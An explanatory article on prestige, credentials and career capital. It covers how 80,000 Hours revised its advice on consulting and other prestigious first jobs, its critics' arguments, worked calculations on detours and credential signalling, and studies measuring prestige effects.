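# Prestige, credentials and impact in career choice: the advice of 80,000 Hours and its critics

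## What is career capital, and how has 80,000 Hours changed its advice on prestigious jobs?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It began in 2011 and grew out of a student society in Oxford. At first, its advice was mainly for people whom 80,000 Hours (2016) described as talented graduates in their twenties. The name is the number of hours in a working life of 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd, the founder and president, wrote its career guide. The organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. According to a survey of the movement, more people have entered it through 80,000 Hours than through any other single route.

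When they leave university, many readers of 80,000 Hours must choose whether to take a job that addresses a problem they care about or first spend some years at a well-known firm, such as the consultancy McKinsey, on the theory that the training and the name will let them do more later. 80,000 Hours once gave such firms a prominent place in its advice, but later called that a mistake.

### Career capital and its five parts

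Both the old advice and the correction depend on the idea of career capital. The term comes from *So Good They Can't Ignore You*, a book by the computer scientist Cal Newport. The chapter *Career capital* in the 2026 edition of the guide defines it as anything that puts a person in a better position to make a difference in the future.

Todd divides career capital into five parts and treats skills and knowledge as the most important. Connections are the people someone meets through a job, including collaborators, mentors, friends and contacts in new fields. Credentials are anything that proves a skill to a future employer, such as a law degree, a past achievement, a reference or a reputation. Character covers traits such as integrity, honesty and wise judgement, and Todd includes it because colleagues and incentives shape a person over time. Runway is how long someone could live comfortably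 with no income, which depends on spending as much as on savings.

80,000 Hours added character to the list later. Its old guide listed only the other four and put personality traits under skills (80,000 Hours, 2017). The *Career capital* entry in the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still listed four in 2022. The change matters particularly for prestigious jobs, because once character is on the list, a job can reduce career capital as well as add to it.

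Skills, credentials and prestige are different things, though people who discuss good first jobs often confuse them. A skill is something a person can do. A credential is evidence of the skill that others can check. Prestige is the general esteem that attaches to an institution or a title, whatever a person did there. For a programmer, writing good code is a skill, and a public collection of that code on the website GitHub is a credential that doesn't depend on a famous institution. A year at Google carries prestige, and an employer may treat it as a credential too, but the employer can't learn from the name alone what the programmer built.

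Todd's test for separating prestige from skill is to imagine that you could never tell anyone you had done the job. If you would no longer want it, you are probably after the prestige. The test is useful but blunt, because keeping the job secret also removes its value as a credential. Someone who takes a dull job because a particular employer is known to value it would fail the test but might still be choosing sensibly.

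### The prestige trap

A person falls into a prestige trap by choosing a job or degree for its status when another option would better serve their own aims. The phrase is the title of an essay, *The Prestige Trap* (2020), by a student who left Harvard midway through junior year, at the height of on-campus recruiting, when students compete for internships at a short list of companies. The student's classmates focused on finance, big tech and consulting, and nearly half of those who went straight into work chose one of these industries.

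The essayist was more struck by how narrow the choices were within each industry. Aspiring consultants focused on McKinsey, Bain and BCG and ignored smaller firms with similar pay. Would-be engineers talked about Google and Facebook but never mentioned Nvidia.

Other counts show the same concentration, though they use different categories. The Harvard Crimson's *A Value Proposition* (2020) reported that 63 per cent of that year's graduating class said they were entering finance, technology or consulting. Fortune (2025) reported that half of the previous year's Harvard graduates took jobs in finance, consulting or Big Tech, whereas in the 1970s about one in twenty went into careers like finance or consulting. Neither figure shows why graduates chose these jobs. Money is an obvious alternative explanation to prestige, since 40 per cent of the employed graduates in the class of 2024 started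 on more than $110,000. The essayist's point about smaller firms with similar pay is based on observing classmates rather than on measurement.

The essay's own explanation starts with university admissions. For most students at an elite university, getting in is the most impressive thing they have done so far. People praise them for the admission rather than for whatever earned it, so they learn to pursue the next credential in the same way. In passages that Nielsen (2021) reproduced, the essayist compares them to a student with too many deadlines, who can get an A by working out how to beat the test instead of grappling with the material. An employee can treat the annual review the same way. Others may then take a Stanford computer science degree as proof of first-rate programming, although the person who holds it knows that it isn't.

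Some of the essay's readers objected that this was easy to say from Harvard. They attended universities without famous names, and employers had rejected every application they sent. In February 2022, the essayist conceded in notes on the annotation service Hypothesis (2022) that these readers were "100% right" and that it would be a lie to say prestige does not matter. The essayist had written for peers who already had so much prestige that a little more added almost nothing. But the essayist did not advise the other readers to seek a prestigious job next, declining to speak for an experience the essayist had not shared.

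The same notes revise the essay in two more ways. First, the essay had probably overstated the harm, because a surprising share of the author's friends had since left finance, tech and consulting for quite varied work. Second, prestige helps with later applications only where interviewers select for it, which tends to mean more jobs of the same kind. Which jobs count as prestigious also depends on the audience. The author grew up in a place where prestige meant becoming a doctor, and had never heard of McKinsey before college.

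### How consulting came to be recommended, and then not

80,000 Hours recommended consulting for the flexibility it offered. In its old guide, it argued roughly that young people do not know which jobs will exist in twenty years, and that their interests will change more than they expect. The most pressing problem may change too. In the 1960s it looked like nuclear war, and hardly anyone had heard of climate change. Young people should therefore build career capital that keeps its value across many possible futures, such as management or marketing skills rather than expertise in Kenyan microfinance.

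Consulting builds highly flexible career capital, since consultants see many industries and later move into nearly all of them. In the book version of its guide, 80,000 Hours named the failure to build flexible career capital as one of two common early-career mistakes. Its list of the most flexible first jobs put the technology sector first and management consulting second. 80,000 Hours also cited the example of Rob Mather, who worked in sales and consulting before founding the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity then ranked among the most cost-effective in the world.

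But the book also said there was probably something better than consulting for readers with a clearer idea of their long-term aims, and its wider list of good first jobs included a few top nonprofits. Beckstead (2015), in *Management consulting (for skill-building & earning to give)*, a review for the same site, recommended consulting to people with strong academic records who were unsure of their plans and had no high-impact alternative immediately available. He also recommended it to some people who wanted to earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income.

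Readers seem to have remembered the recommendation but not its conditions. 80,000 Hours tried to clarify its views as early as November 2015, in *Working at effective altruist organisations*. It responded to the common worry that jobs inside the movement provide worse career capital by saying that they are good for it in some respects and bad in others. But the 2017 book still had consulting near the top of its list.

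The first formal admission came in the *Annual review December 2017*. Under the heading "Mistakes and issues", 80,000 Hours reported that some engaged readers were choosing consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship, which it now thought were rarely the best early options for people focused on its top problem areas. It gave three reasons:

- Narrow career capital, useful in only a few paths, usually beats the flexible kind for someone who already knows which problem to work on.
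- Jobs with immediate impact can build good career capital too.
- In some fields a committed recruit was worth much more now than a few years later, which lowers the value of time spent preparing. (A year on, 80,000 Hours wrote that it should have been more sceptical of its survey figures on this point, though it did not think they changed its core advice.)

The entry's title, "People misunderstand our views on career capital", is a little generous to the organisation, because a reader who had no settled plan and went into consulting for the flexibility had understood the guide correctly. The organisation is franker in the text, where it acknowledges that the guide had put too much emphasis on flexibility and that a page ranking careers had listed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top.

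80,000 Hours planned to publish a clarifying article in January 2018 and a rewrite of the chapter later that year, but neither appeared on time. Its review of 2018, published in May 2019, included the heading "We still haven't updated our writing on career capital". According to the page *Our mistakes*, staff had drafted two major articles but published neither because Todd was short of writing time. The equivalent of two full-time employees looked after all content, one of them mostly on the podcast, and the site had hundreds of old pages. The old chapter continued to misrepresent the organisation's views, and staff added a warning note at the top a year later than they thought they should have.

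80,000 Hours published the promised explanation in 2019, in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths, policy, startups*. Todd still called consulting a good option for career capital, but argued that anyone able to get an offer from a top firm could probably find something better by searching more widely. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours attributes its mistake partly to communication. The idea that a consultant might do more good than a charity worker is surprising and easy to remember, and the organisation had underestimated how hard such an idea is to correct once it has spread, and how much nuance is lost as it spreads. Todd stood by the original claim, which compared prestigious corporate jobs with *typical* nonprofit jobs, but readers took it to cover all nonprofit jobs, including those at the best organisations working on the most pressing problems.

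The organisation's priorities had also changed. By 2019 it most wanted people to enter policy and research positions in niche areas, and corporate jobs are not the best way into those. It had come to put less weight on earning to give, which removed one of the main reasons for keeping a high-paying option open. It had also grown more confident about which problems mattered most, so flexibility was less valuable. These are reasons to change the advice more than evidence that the earlier advice was wrong, and someone who does not share the organisation's list of top problems has less reason to follow the new advice. Todd added that he had seen how more careers developed, and that corporate jobs had not advanced people as quickly as expected. Not everyone in the movement welcomed the turn towards specific skills. Richard Ngo, in *The career and the community* (2019), thought it undervalued career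 capital more broadly.

A February 2023 PDF of the book still included the old chapter in which 80,000 Hours (2023) warned against "not building flexible career capital", more than five years after the review in which the organisation disowned that emphasis.

### The position in 2026

Penguin published the revised guide as a book on 26 May 2026 in the United States and two days later in Britain. Todd had spent most of a year on the revision, and 80,000 Hours said the advice on career capital was among the parts he updated in light of AI. The self-published edition reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hopes the new one will reach about 200,000 within two years.

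The chapter opens, as it did in 2017, with Kate, who went straight from university into a nonprofit and soon found she could not advance. She moved to the corporate sector for several years and thinks she would have been further ahead if she had started there. So the guide has kept its warning against failing to invest in yourself. Todd supports it with figures showing that average income peaks in the forties or fifties at more than double its level at 25.

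80,000 Hours has replaced its warning about flexibility with one about "not figuring out what will advance you most efficiently". Under that heading it lists consulting as an example to be wary of, along with finance, law, professional services and teaching schemes such as Teach First. Todd calls such jobs, in many cases, an expensive form of procrastination. The same warning covers unnecessary degrees. Lauren Kuhns went on from a master's in psychology to a PhD despite her doubts, disliked it, and found afterwards that it did little to get her the jobs she wanted. Rashida Polk, a nurse for eight years, entered technology policy through a fellowship instead of another degree, and in under two years was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19. These examples were selected, so they cannot show how often the direct route works. Todd advises asking people a few steps ahead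 in the field what would move a newcomer forward fastest.

A new third mistake is waiting too long to have an impact. Todd compares spending two years at a nonprofit with spending two years at the accounting firm Deloitte before moving to one. The Deloitte route makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior nonprofit role.

Todd still considers credentials useful. He writes that gaining career capital should normally be the biggest priority at the very start of a career, and tells readers considering a job to ask what they might achieve there that would convince the people they hope to work with. He criticizes collecting generic credentials for years when something meaningful was possible much sooner. He presents this as the opposite error to Kate's and says that readers have to balance the two.

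How to balance them depends on how long a person's work can still matter and on how much a detour would add. In 2019 Todd was unsure how urgent it was to make a difference soon. The 2026 chapter leaves readers to estimate their own time horizon, but adds that anyone who expects AI to change everything within five years should set a higher bar for delay, though nobody should be certain of that date. Even with five years left, a detour can be worthwhile. If one year of preparation makes a person 30 per cent more productive for the other four, they do 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of work, against 5 if they start at once. The break-even gain over those five years is 25 per cent for a one-year detour and about 67 per cent for a two-year one. The gain has to be measured against what the person would have learned in the direct job, so a firm's excellent training helps only to the extent that it is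 better than the training there.

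## When does a prestigious job slow a person down?

A prestigious job slows a person down when they could have spent the same years better in another job. In its 2019 article on consulting, 80,000 Hours argued that this happens often. It reasoned that the work it most wants people to do, such as research or policy on emerging technologies, requires specialised knowledge and contacts in the field, and that people gain little of either in consulting, investment banking or corporate law. In its view, someone who can get an offer from a top consultancy can often get a job closer to the problem they want to work on, and would learn there what the work requires.

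The premise about specialised knowledge holds for some problems more than others. Todd thinks such knowledge matters less in global health, where people often recommend consulting. The premise about direct routes matters more, since a consultant who had no other way into a field has lost nothing by consulting first. The routes Todd lists include assisting a researcher at a top think tank, working for a member of Congress, studying economics or machine learning at graduate school, and joining a promising startup. He says that a person with an offer from McKinsey, Bain or BCG has a chance at the best positions of this kind, not that the average one is better than the offer.

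80,000 Hours judges, without citing data, that a person who searches widely has a 65 per cent or higher chance of finding something better than consulting. Elsewhere in the article, Todd guesses that consulting is the best option for perhaps 10 per cent of the people who might get into it. If both guesses are right, up to a quarter of these people have a better option but would not find it even after a wide search.

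### Consulting against a good nonprofit job

Todd compared strategy consulting, which he considers the best of the prestigious generalist jobs, with a job at a good nonprofit working on a top problem. He chose the nonprofit job for the comparison because people often consider it the worst start for career capital.

A consultant mostly meets other consultants and the staff of client companies. Consulting firms' alumni networks reach into many industries, and some alumni may later take an interest in doing good. But a nonprofit employee works alongside people who know the problem the nonprofit is trying to solve and could become collaborators or mentors. The employee also learns more about that problem, whereas consultants Todd knew had learned about merger law, sewage companies and the IT systems of Japanese banks.

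The two jobs are more evenly matched on skills. Consultants get better at communication, problem-solving and some kinds of research, and their firms have much larger training budgets. But consultants rarely manage anyone in their first few years, whereas a junior at a nonprofit may soon manage volunteers or freelancers. Consultants also learn operations inside large corporations, while most of the organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended were academic institutes or nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff, which needed people to set up and run basic systems.

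Working at McKinsey signals intelligence, competence and conscientiousness. But 80,000 Hours argues that someone able to get the job can probably demonstrate those qualities already, for instance through an academic record. Todd suggests that for a career in AI policy, a year at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then at Oxford University, might impress future employers more than a corporate year. He adds that academics may even count the corporate year slightly against a candidate. He offers these as impressions, and they apply best to people whose records were already strong.

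Either job could be the better personal fit. People achieve most where they fit best, and many readers of 80,000 Hours would find the nonprofit more motivating. It is also easier to stand out in a neglected field. But the nonprofit is riskier, because someone who achieves little there leaves without a famous employer on their CV.

Consulting is clearly better only for building savings, and the advantage is smaller than one would expect from the salaries, because consultants, whose colleagues spend a lot, often save less than they had hoped.

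Todd is not a neutral judge here, since he founded a nonprofit and cites his own career as an example. He would probably have gone into investing, and he thinks 80,000 Hours gave him better career capital. The comparison also depends heavily on the word "good". In *Which jobs best advance your career?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide, he warns that small nonprofits are more likely to be dysfunctional than small companies, because a charity can keep going as long as it tells donors a good story.

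A calculation in the same chapter explains part of the difference between employers. Suppose an organisation has one manager for every five juniors and does not grow. If managers stay nine years and juniors three, a third of a management post opens for every five juniors during a junior's stay, so each junior has about a 1 in 15 chance of promotion. If the organisation instead doubles in size every three years, growth adds one more post, and a one-in-four chance that the manager moves up adds a quarter of a post. The chance of promotion rises to about 32 per cent. The calculation favours employers that are growing, whatever their sector; Kate, whose story opens the guide's chapter on career capital, hit her ceiling at a nonprofit.

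### What happened to people who took the detour

By 2019, 80,000 Hours had followed its advisees' careers for seven years. Some had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then come back to work on social problems. Most of these people did not seem to have gained more useful skills than those who had focused on impact throughout, or to have reached positions they would not have reached anyway. Some of those who had focused on impact had raised millions of dollars for charity, founded new fields or attended Y Combinator, a programme for startups.

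This is weak evidence. There was no control group, and Todd gives no counts. People chose their own paths, so those who went straight into direct work may have had the best offers or the firmest plans. Todd claims only that the people who took corporate jobs were not clearly better off, not that they ended up worse off. He declines to call their choices mistakes, partly because there were fewer alternatives at the time.

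Still, his argument holds even if the two paths leave people equally skilled and equally senior, because someone who spent two years advising sewage companies has done two years' less work on the problem.

The article's most detailed individual example is Lewis Bollard, who spent a year at Bain and later became a programme officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He told 80,000 Hours that he had taken the Bain job as "a sort of a cop out", because he was not yet ready to work full-time on animal advocacy and jobs were scarce. He did not think he had gained many useful skills, and said he had mainly learned about particular business sectors. But he thought consulting could teach useful skills to someone who wanted to manage a nonprofit, and could make sense for someone who planned to donate.

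*Anonymous answers*, 80,000 Hours' interviews with people whose work it admired, contains conflicting opinions. One interviewee thought consulting made people worse thinkers, more concerned with style than substance. Another said that people who came from the private sector were basically starting fresh. A third, however, thought it was an enormous mistake to choose a job for its impact in the first year, because the most successful people this interviewee knew had often needed 5 to 20 years before they could do much that was useful. That is a good argument for patience, but it doesn't settle whether a consultancy is a good place to spend those years.

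### How large a gain makes up for the delay

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let T be the time horizon in years, d the length of a detour with no impact, and g the extra productivity it brings, measured against where the direct path would have left the same person. The direct path yields T years of work and the detour yields (T − d)(1 + g). The detour therefore pays if

(T − d)(1 + g) > T, which means g > d/(T − d).

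Todd's example, a one-year detour for a 30 per cent gain, is worthwhile over five years. The table shows the gain needed over five years and over longer periods.

| Time horizon | One-year detour | Two-year detour | Five-year detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25% | 67% | never pays |
| 10 years | 11% | 25% | 100% |
| 20 years | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 40 years | 3% | 5% | 14% |

The formula assumes that the gain lasts for the rest of a person's career, which makes two years at a consultancy look like a small sacrifice for a 22-year-old with an ordinary career ahead. But people on the direct path will probably catch up at some point. If the advantage lasts only L years, the detour is worthwhile when g × L exceeds d. A two-year detour whose benefit fades after ten years therefore needs a gain of more than 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the benefit lasted for the rest of the career.

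The formula also assumes that people leave when they planned to. Roytburg (2025), in *The Bermuda Triangle of Talent*, described the work of Simon van Teutem, a Dutch journalist who turned down McKinsey and Morgan Stanley and then interviewed 212 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Van Teutem concluded that most people expect to leave after two or three years and that very few do. One lawyer had planned to leave for policy work as soon as he paid off his student loans. His spending rose with his income, and he was still at the firm in his mid-forties.

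Van Teutem's interviews may over-represent people who stayed, and 80,000 Hours has worked with many who did switch. But even if only one in five people who would otherwise have done direct work never comes back, the average gain needed to justify a two-year detour in a 40-year career rises from 5 per cent to 32 per cent. Todd suggests that anyone who takes a detour stay involved in small ways, such as attending conferences, volunteering or donating 1 per cent of income.

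Another simplification makes the detour look worse, because the formula counts the first years of direct work in full. 80,000 Hours says that most people have little impact in their first job compared with what they can do later. If an early year is worth half a later one, the required gain halves, and a two-year detour over five years needs a gain of 33 per cent instead of 67.

In a footnote to the 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours concedes that a single time horizon is a simplification, because opportunities may shrink as other people take them or grow as a turning point approaches. Todd suggests estimating a horizon for each scenario and averaging them. The answer also depends on the type of work. People who build a movement get compounding returns from starting early, while in some research what matters is the total done before a deadline.

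### Why people overrate prestige

Much of the pull of prestigious jobs comes from how universities and employers organise recruitment. For *Career Funneling*, Binder, Davis and Bloom (2016) interviewed 56 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford. None had known anything about consulting before university, and only two, both with parents on Wall Street, had known much about finance. One Stanford graduate remembered an information session for Bain on the first day of classes, with applications to the three big consultancies due about two weeks later. Students with a long record of winning competitions saw their friends competing for these jobs and joined in.

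Many students also worried that they had no practical skills, and the firms promised to train them. Over time, students came to see employers that did not recruit on campus as ordinary. One Stanford graduate who cared deeply about education gave up the idea of getting a teaching credential because she felt she could not "just be a teacher" with a Stanford degree.

Binder and colleagues first looked for interviewees in finance, consulting and law clubs, so their sample cannot show how common these experiences are. But the account fits a survey they cite, in which about 31 per cent of Harvard's class of 2014 were going into finance or consulting and only 6 per cent wanted to be in those fields in ten years' time.

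Recruiting schedules also push students toward consulting. 80,000 Hours points out that consultancies make offers around September, while graduate schools and most other employers decide between December and February. A student may have to answer the firm before hearing from anyone else, and a cautious student will accept. Todd recommends trying out alternatives before the final year, for instance through a policy internship.

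Fewer Harvard graduates go straight into consulting, finance, law or tech than the usual figure suggests. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours cites the class of 2024 to say that more than half of Harvard students go into these fields. But *The Graduating Class of 2024* (Yan and Girma, 2024) reported that only 58 per cent of that class went straight into work, so the figure must mean more than half of that group. *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) found that 62 per cent of respondents were going straight into work. Of these, nearly a fifth chose finance, 17 per cent consulting and 15 per cent technology, which together make up about a third of all respondents.

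The guide adds that other elite universities look similar. In The Daily Princetonian's *After Princeton* (2026), 9.2 per cent of all respondents were going into finance, compared with roughly 12 per cent of all respondents at Harvard. The most common plan at Princeton was graduate school or academia.

In a survey by Avila Edwards and colleagues, more than half of the Harvard graduates entering consulting or finance said salary or prestige was their main motive, compared with 13 per cent of the other graduates. The survey counted the two motives together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Van Teutem thinks status and the illusion of keeping every option open draw people in before the money does.

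People who leave this competition for effective altruism can find another competition for prestige there. An interviewee in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* compared the organisation's "priority paths", the careers it most recommends, with prestigious jobs in law and finance. Other members of the movement respect people who take these paths, and there is plenty of advice on how to succeed in them. The interviewee supported the priority paths but worried that people chose them too readily over work that suited them better, and thought the evidence for some of them was weaker than people assumed. Another interviewee said that the movement gives little credit for a decade in government with no visible results, even though such a career may have a small chance of enormous influence.

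Todd's test is to imagine that you could never tell anyone about the job. This removes both kinds of status, so it can rule out useful credentials. Imagining instead that only the people who might hire you next could know about the job avoids this problem. 80,000 Hours makes nearly the same point in its 2026 guide, where it says that the person to impress is a future employer, "not your Dad".

### Whether AI makes junior corporate jobs riskier

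In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours gives a newer reason for caution. Standardised junior office jobs seem to be among the easiest for AI to replace, which makes the big-firm route less attractive than before, "or at least higher risk". Todd is less critical of such firms than van Teutem, because he has worked with many people who learned a lot at them.

Payroll records give this some support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate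 tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Other researchers interpret the slowdown differently. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.

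There is little evidence about the prestigious firms themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns against treating the payroll result as a forecast for investment banking or accounting, although many entry-level finance jobs consist of information processing of the kind AI speeds up. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of PwC in the United States said the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists. By The Harvard Crimson's count, 14 per cent of Harvard graduates entering work went into consulting in 2025. The share rose to 17 per cent in 2026, even though around 70 per cent of those entering consulting that year expected AI to reduce their job prospects.

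If firms are adjusting by hiring less, the risk falls mainly on people who do not yet have an offer. Someone who has one has more reason to ask whether the job will still teach them anything. The direct routes are not obviously safer, because a research assistant at a think tank also spends much of the day reading, summarising and drafting. In an experiment, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks were more complex. An applicant can therefore learn more about the risk by asking what work juniors do than from the firm's name.

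## How much is prestige worth as career capital?

A job can impress future employers even if it teaches a person little. Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety, thought effective altruists gave this too little weight. In *The career and the community* (March 2019), he advised most of them to prioritise career capital for the first few years of their careers, and perhaps longer, which usually meant working outside the movement's own organisations.

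### The case for a conventional start

Ngo thought people often owe their influence to their networks and credentials as well as their skills. He wrote that much of the value of getting into Harvard or Y Combinator comes from the signal it sends and from access to contacts and money. 80,000 Hours had recently written that the movement was short of people with particular skills, and Ngo worried that readers would pursue those skills and neglect everything else that makes a person effective.

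He also assumed that people can learn the most important skills in many jobs. Someone who has led one team can lead most others, and a PhD teaches research in a field more than it builds expertise on one topic. If that is right, graduates should go wherever the teaching is best. Ngo thought almost all the best mentors were people outside the movement, such as professors who supervise well or entrepreneurs who have built several companies.

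Ngo's last premise was that early work is worth far less than later work. A new graduate costs an employer money and takes up a supervisor's time, and he guessed that the employer sees no net benefit for the first six months to two years. He thought that someone who returned to direct work with experience might be more than ten times as valuable as the same person fresh from university. He labelled all three premises as assumptions and said he was very uncertain about the tenfold figure.

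A conventional career can also lead to opportunities that no adviser could have recommended in advance. Ngo gave the example of a senior World Bank executive, who can change governments' priorities. It would be reckless to tell a student to bet a career on reaching that position, but after a couple of years on the path the student would have a much better idea of the odds. The movement recommended politics in 2019 but had not done so a few years earlier, and Ngo wondered what else its list was missing.

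The premise about early work has good support. 80,000 Hours reports in its 2026 guide that expert researchers and creative workers usually peak between 30 and 60, when they produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. Older founders of software startups are about twice as likely to succeed as younger ones. But people also gain experience in direct work, so these figures and Ngo's tenfold guess don't measure how much a detour adds.

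### Why both sides cite Jason Matheny

Ngo's main example was Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington. Ngo was excited about CSET largely because Matheny and his team had excellent networks and credentials, knew how American politics works and were highly competent. Ngo thought these mattered as much as their "skills".

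A member of 80,000 Hours' staff replied to Ngo using the same example. She agreed that credentials and networks are as important as specific skills, but thought they are most useful when relevant to the work a person wants to do. Matheny's credentials and networks were in national security, intelligence, American policy and emerging technology, which are the subjects CSET studies. She argued that if he had spent those years in management consulting or corporate law, he would still have had an impressive network and plenty of prestige, but could not have founded CSET.

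Matheny's credentials were both impressive and relevant, so his career supports both Ngo's claim that skills are not enough and the reply that the field matters. But it can't show how far prestige from an unrelated field would have taken him. The corporate lawyer who fails to found CSET is a plausible but hypothetical example. The reply also depends on people being able to tell early on which credentials will turn out to be relevant, and Ngo's point about politics is a reason to doubt that they can.

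The two were closer on practical advice than their examples suggest. The staff member recommended a top think tank over McKinsey for someone considering policy, since it has nearly as much general prestige and also lets them find out whether policy suits them. Ngo agreed that this was a great first step, and changed one of his two mentions of consulting to a think tank. But he pointed out that few jobs have so many advantages, and that new graduates find them hard to get. Most graduates have to give up some breadth or relevance. For them, 80,000 Hours suggested asking which job would leave them further along their chosen path in five to ten years. In its experience, the narrower job does so more often, though it has no control group to test this.

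### How a credential works as a signal

Employers can't observe ability directly, so they infer it from facts they can check. A credential is informative to the extent that capable people are more likely to have it than other people are. The following calculation uses invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them (20 per cent) could do it well. Among the capable applicants, 120 (60 per cent) hold a certain credential, as do 120 (15 per cent) of the other 800. An applicant with the credential therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being capable, compared with about 11 per cent (80 in 760) for an applicant without it.

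Now suppose the employer gives everyone a work trial, which 90 per cent of capable applicants pass and 2 per cent of the others. Among credential holders, 108 capable people pass and between two and three of the others do, so about 98 per cent of those who pass are capable. Among applicants without the credential, 72 capable people pass and about 14 of the others do, so 84 per cent of those who pass are capable.

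| Chance that the applicant is capable | Before the trial | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 50% | 98% | 9% |
| Without the credential | 11% | 84% | 1% |

The credential makes a difference of almost 40 percentage points before the trial and about 14 points among those who pass. If a credential holder fails the trial, the employer should think slightly less of them than of an untested applicant with no credential. The calculation assumes that the credential does not affect who passes among equally capable people.

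Most employers can't give everyone a trial, though. If this one tests only the 240 credential holders, it misses 80 of the 200 capable applicants, who may be just as good as the people it hires. Credentials therefore matter most when direct evidence is scarce, such as when an employer is drawing up a shortlist or an applicant has never had a job. Donors to a new organisation such as CSET also have to judge the founders by their past, because there is no work to inspect yet.

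A second credential may add much less than the first. If it were equally informative and independent of the first, it would raise the chance that a candidate is capable from 50 to 80 per cent. But consultancies choose people partly for their academic records, so an employer who has already seen an excellent record learns less from the firm's name. This fits with *The Prestige Trap*, which concedes that prestige matters to people who have none.

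A credential's value also depends on whether employers know what it means. 80,000 Hours notes that employers know McKinsey selects people carefully, but find a job at an unknown startup harder to evaluate. The startup employee may have learned more, but needs a reference or a finished piece of work to show it.

### What studies of prestige have measured

Three studies, of colleges, university departments and academic journals, help separate the effects of prestige from the effects of ability, but none measures social impact.

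Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, studied twelve highly selective private US colleges (the eight Ivy League colleges, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Graduates of these colleges do well, which may be because of the education or because the colleges admit unusually able students. To separate the two explanations, the economists used admissions records linked to tax data to compare applicants a college admitted from its waiting list with those it did not.

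This comparison works only if the college was not picking the stronger candidates from its waitlist. Chetty and colleagues tested this by looking at other colleges' decisions, within the group, on the same applicants. Applicants admitted from one college's waitlist were no more likely than the rest to get into the others, which suggests that the choice depended on things like whether the orchestra needed a particular instrument. Children of alumni and of the very rich had an advantage, but the results were similar excluding these applicants.

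Chetty and colleagues found that attending one of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges instead of an average flagship public university (the flagships include Berkeley and Michigan) raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 50 per cent. According to the 2023 version of their paper, it also raised the chance of attending an elite graduate school from 6.2 to 11.7 per cent, and the chance of working at a prestigious firm from 8.0 to 24.5 per cent. The effect on average earnings was small, so the gain in earnings came almost entirely at the very top.

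The researchers defined prestigious firms as those that employ unusually many graduates of the twelve colleges without paying exceptionally high wages. Their list overlaps with rankings of the best hospitals, research institutions and nonprofits, so it includes places someone might go to do good. But the definition is partly circular, since a firm counts as prestigious because these graduates work there. The study isolates the effect of attending one of these colleges, which includes the teaching, classmates and visiting recruiters as well as the name. It supports Ngo's view of what Harvard is worth, but it doesn't show that a 22-year-old who already has a Harvard degree would gain as much again from McKinsey.

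Scientists get prestige from two places, the university that trained them and the one that employs them. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) separated the two for 2,453 tenure-track faculty at the 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They matched pairs of scientists on characteristics such as age, gender and subfield, and compared their first five years in the job.

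In one set of pairs, both scientists worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained at a more prestigious university. That scientist published no more papers than the other but received 301 more citations on average. In another set, the two had similar training and similar records before they were hired, but one worked at a more prestigious department. That scientist published 5.1 more papers and received 344 more citations on average, though the advantage in papers appeared in only 57 per cent of pairs.

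Among people who already have a faculty job, then, where they work is a better predictor of how much they publish than where they trained. Way and colleagues found that productive departments tended to be larger and to have more doctoral students per faculty member, so a prestigious department may offer practical help as well as reputation. However, everyone in the sample had found a faculty job, and a prestigious doctorate helps people get a good one. Hiring committees may also have noticed signs of promise that the researchers could not match on, such as charisma or stronger letters of recommendation.

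The finding gives some support to choosing a job for its working conditions, though it comes from one academic field and measures the number of papers rather than their usefulness. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice to people who don't yet know where they want to end up. It would usually prefer an unknown organisation with an excellent mentor to a famous graduate school with a supervisor who hates students.

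Both studies compare different people, however carefully the researchers chose them. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) held the work itself constant by using a single finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who both also worked on the study. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so their affiliation was also the same. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some no name.

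Of those who answered an invitation naming Smith, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5 per cent for Inoua. To keep this difference from distorting the main comparison, Huber and colleagues looked at reviewers who had accepted an invitation with no name on it and then received a manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Rejection was recommended by 22.6 per cent of those who saw Smith's name, 48.2 per cent of those who saw no name and 65.4 per cent of those who saw Inoua's.

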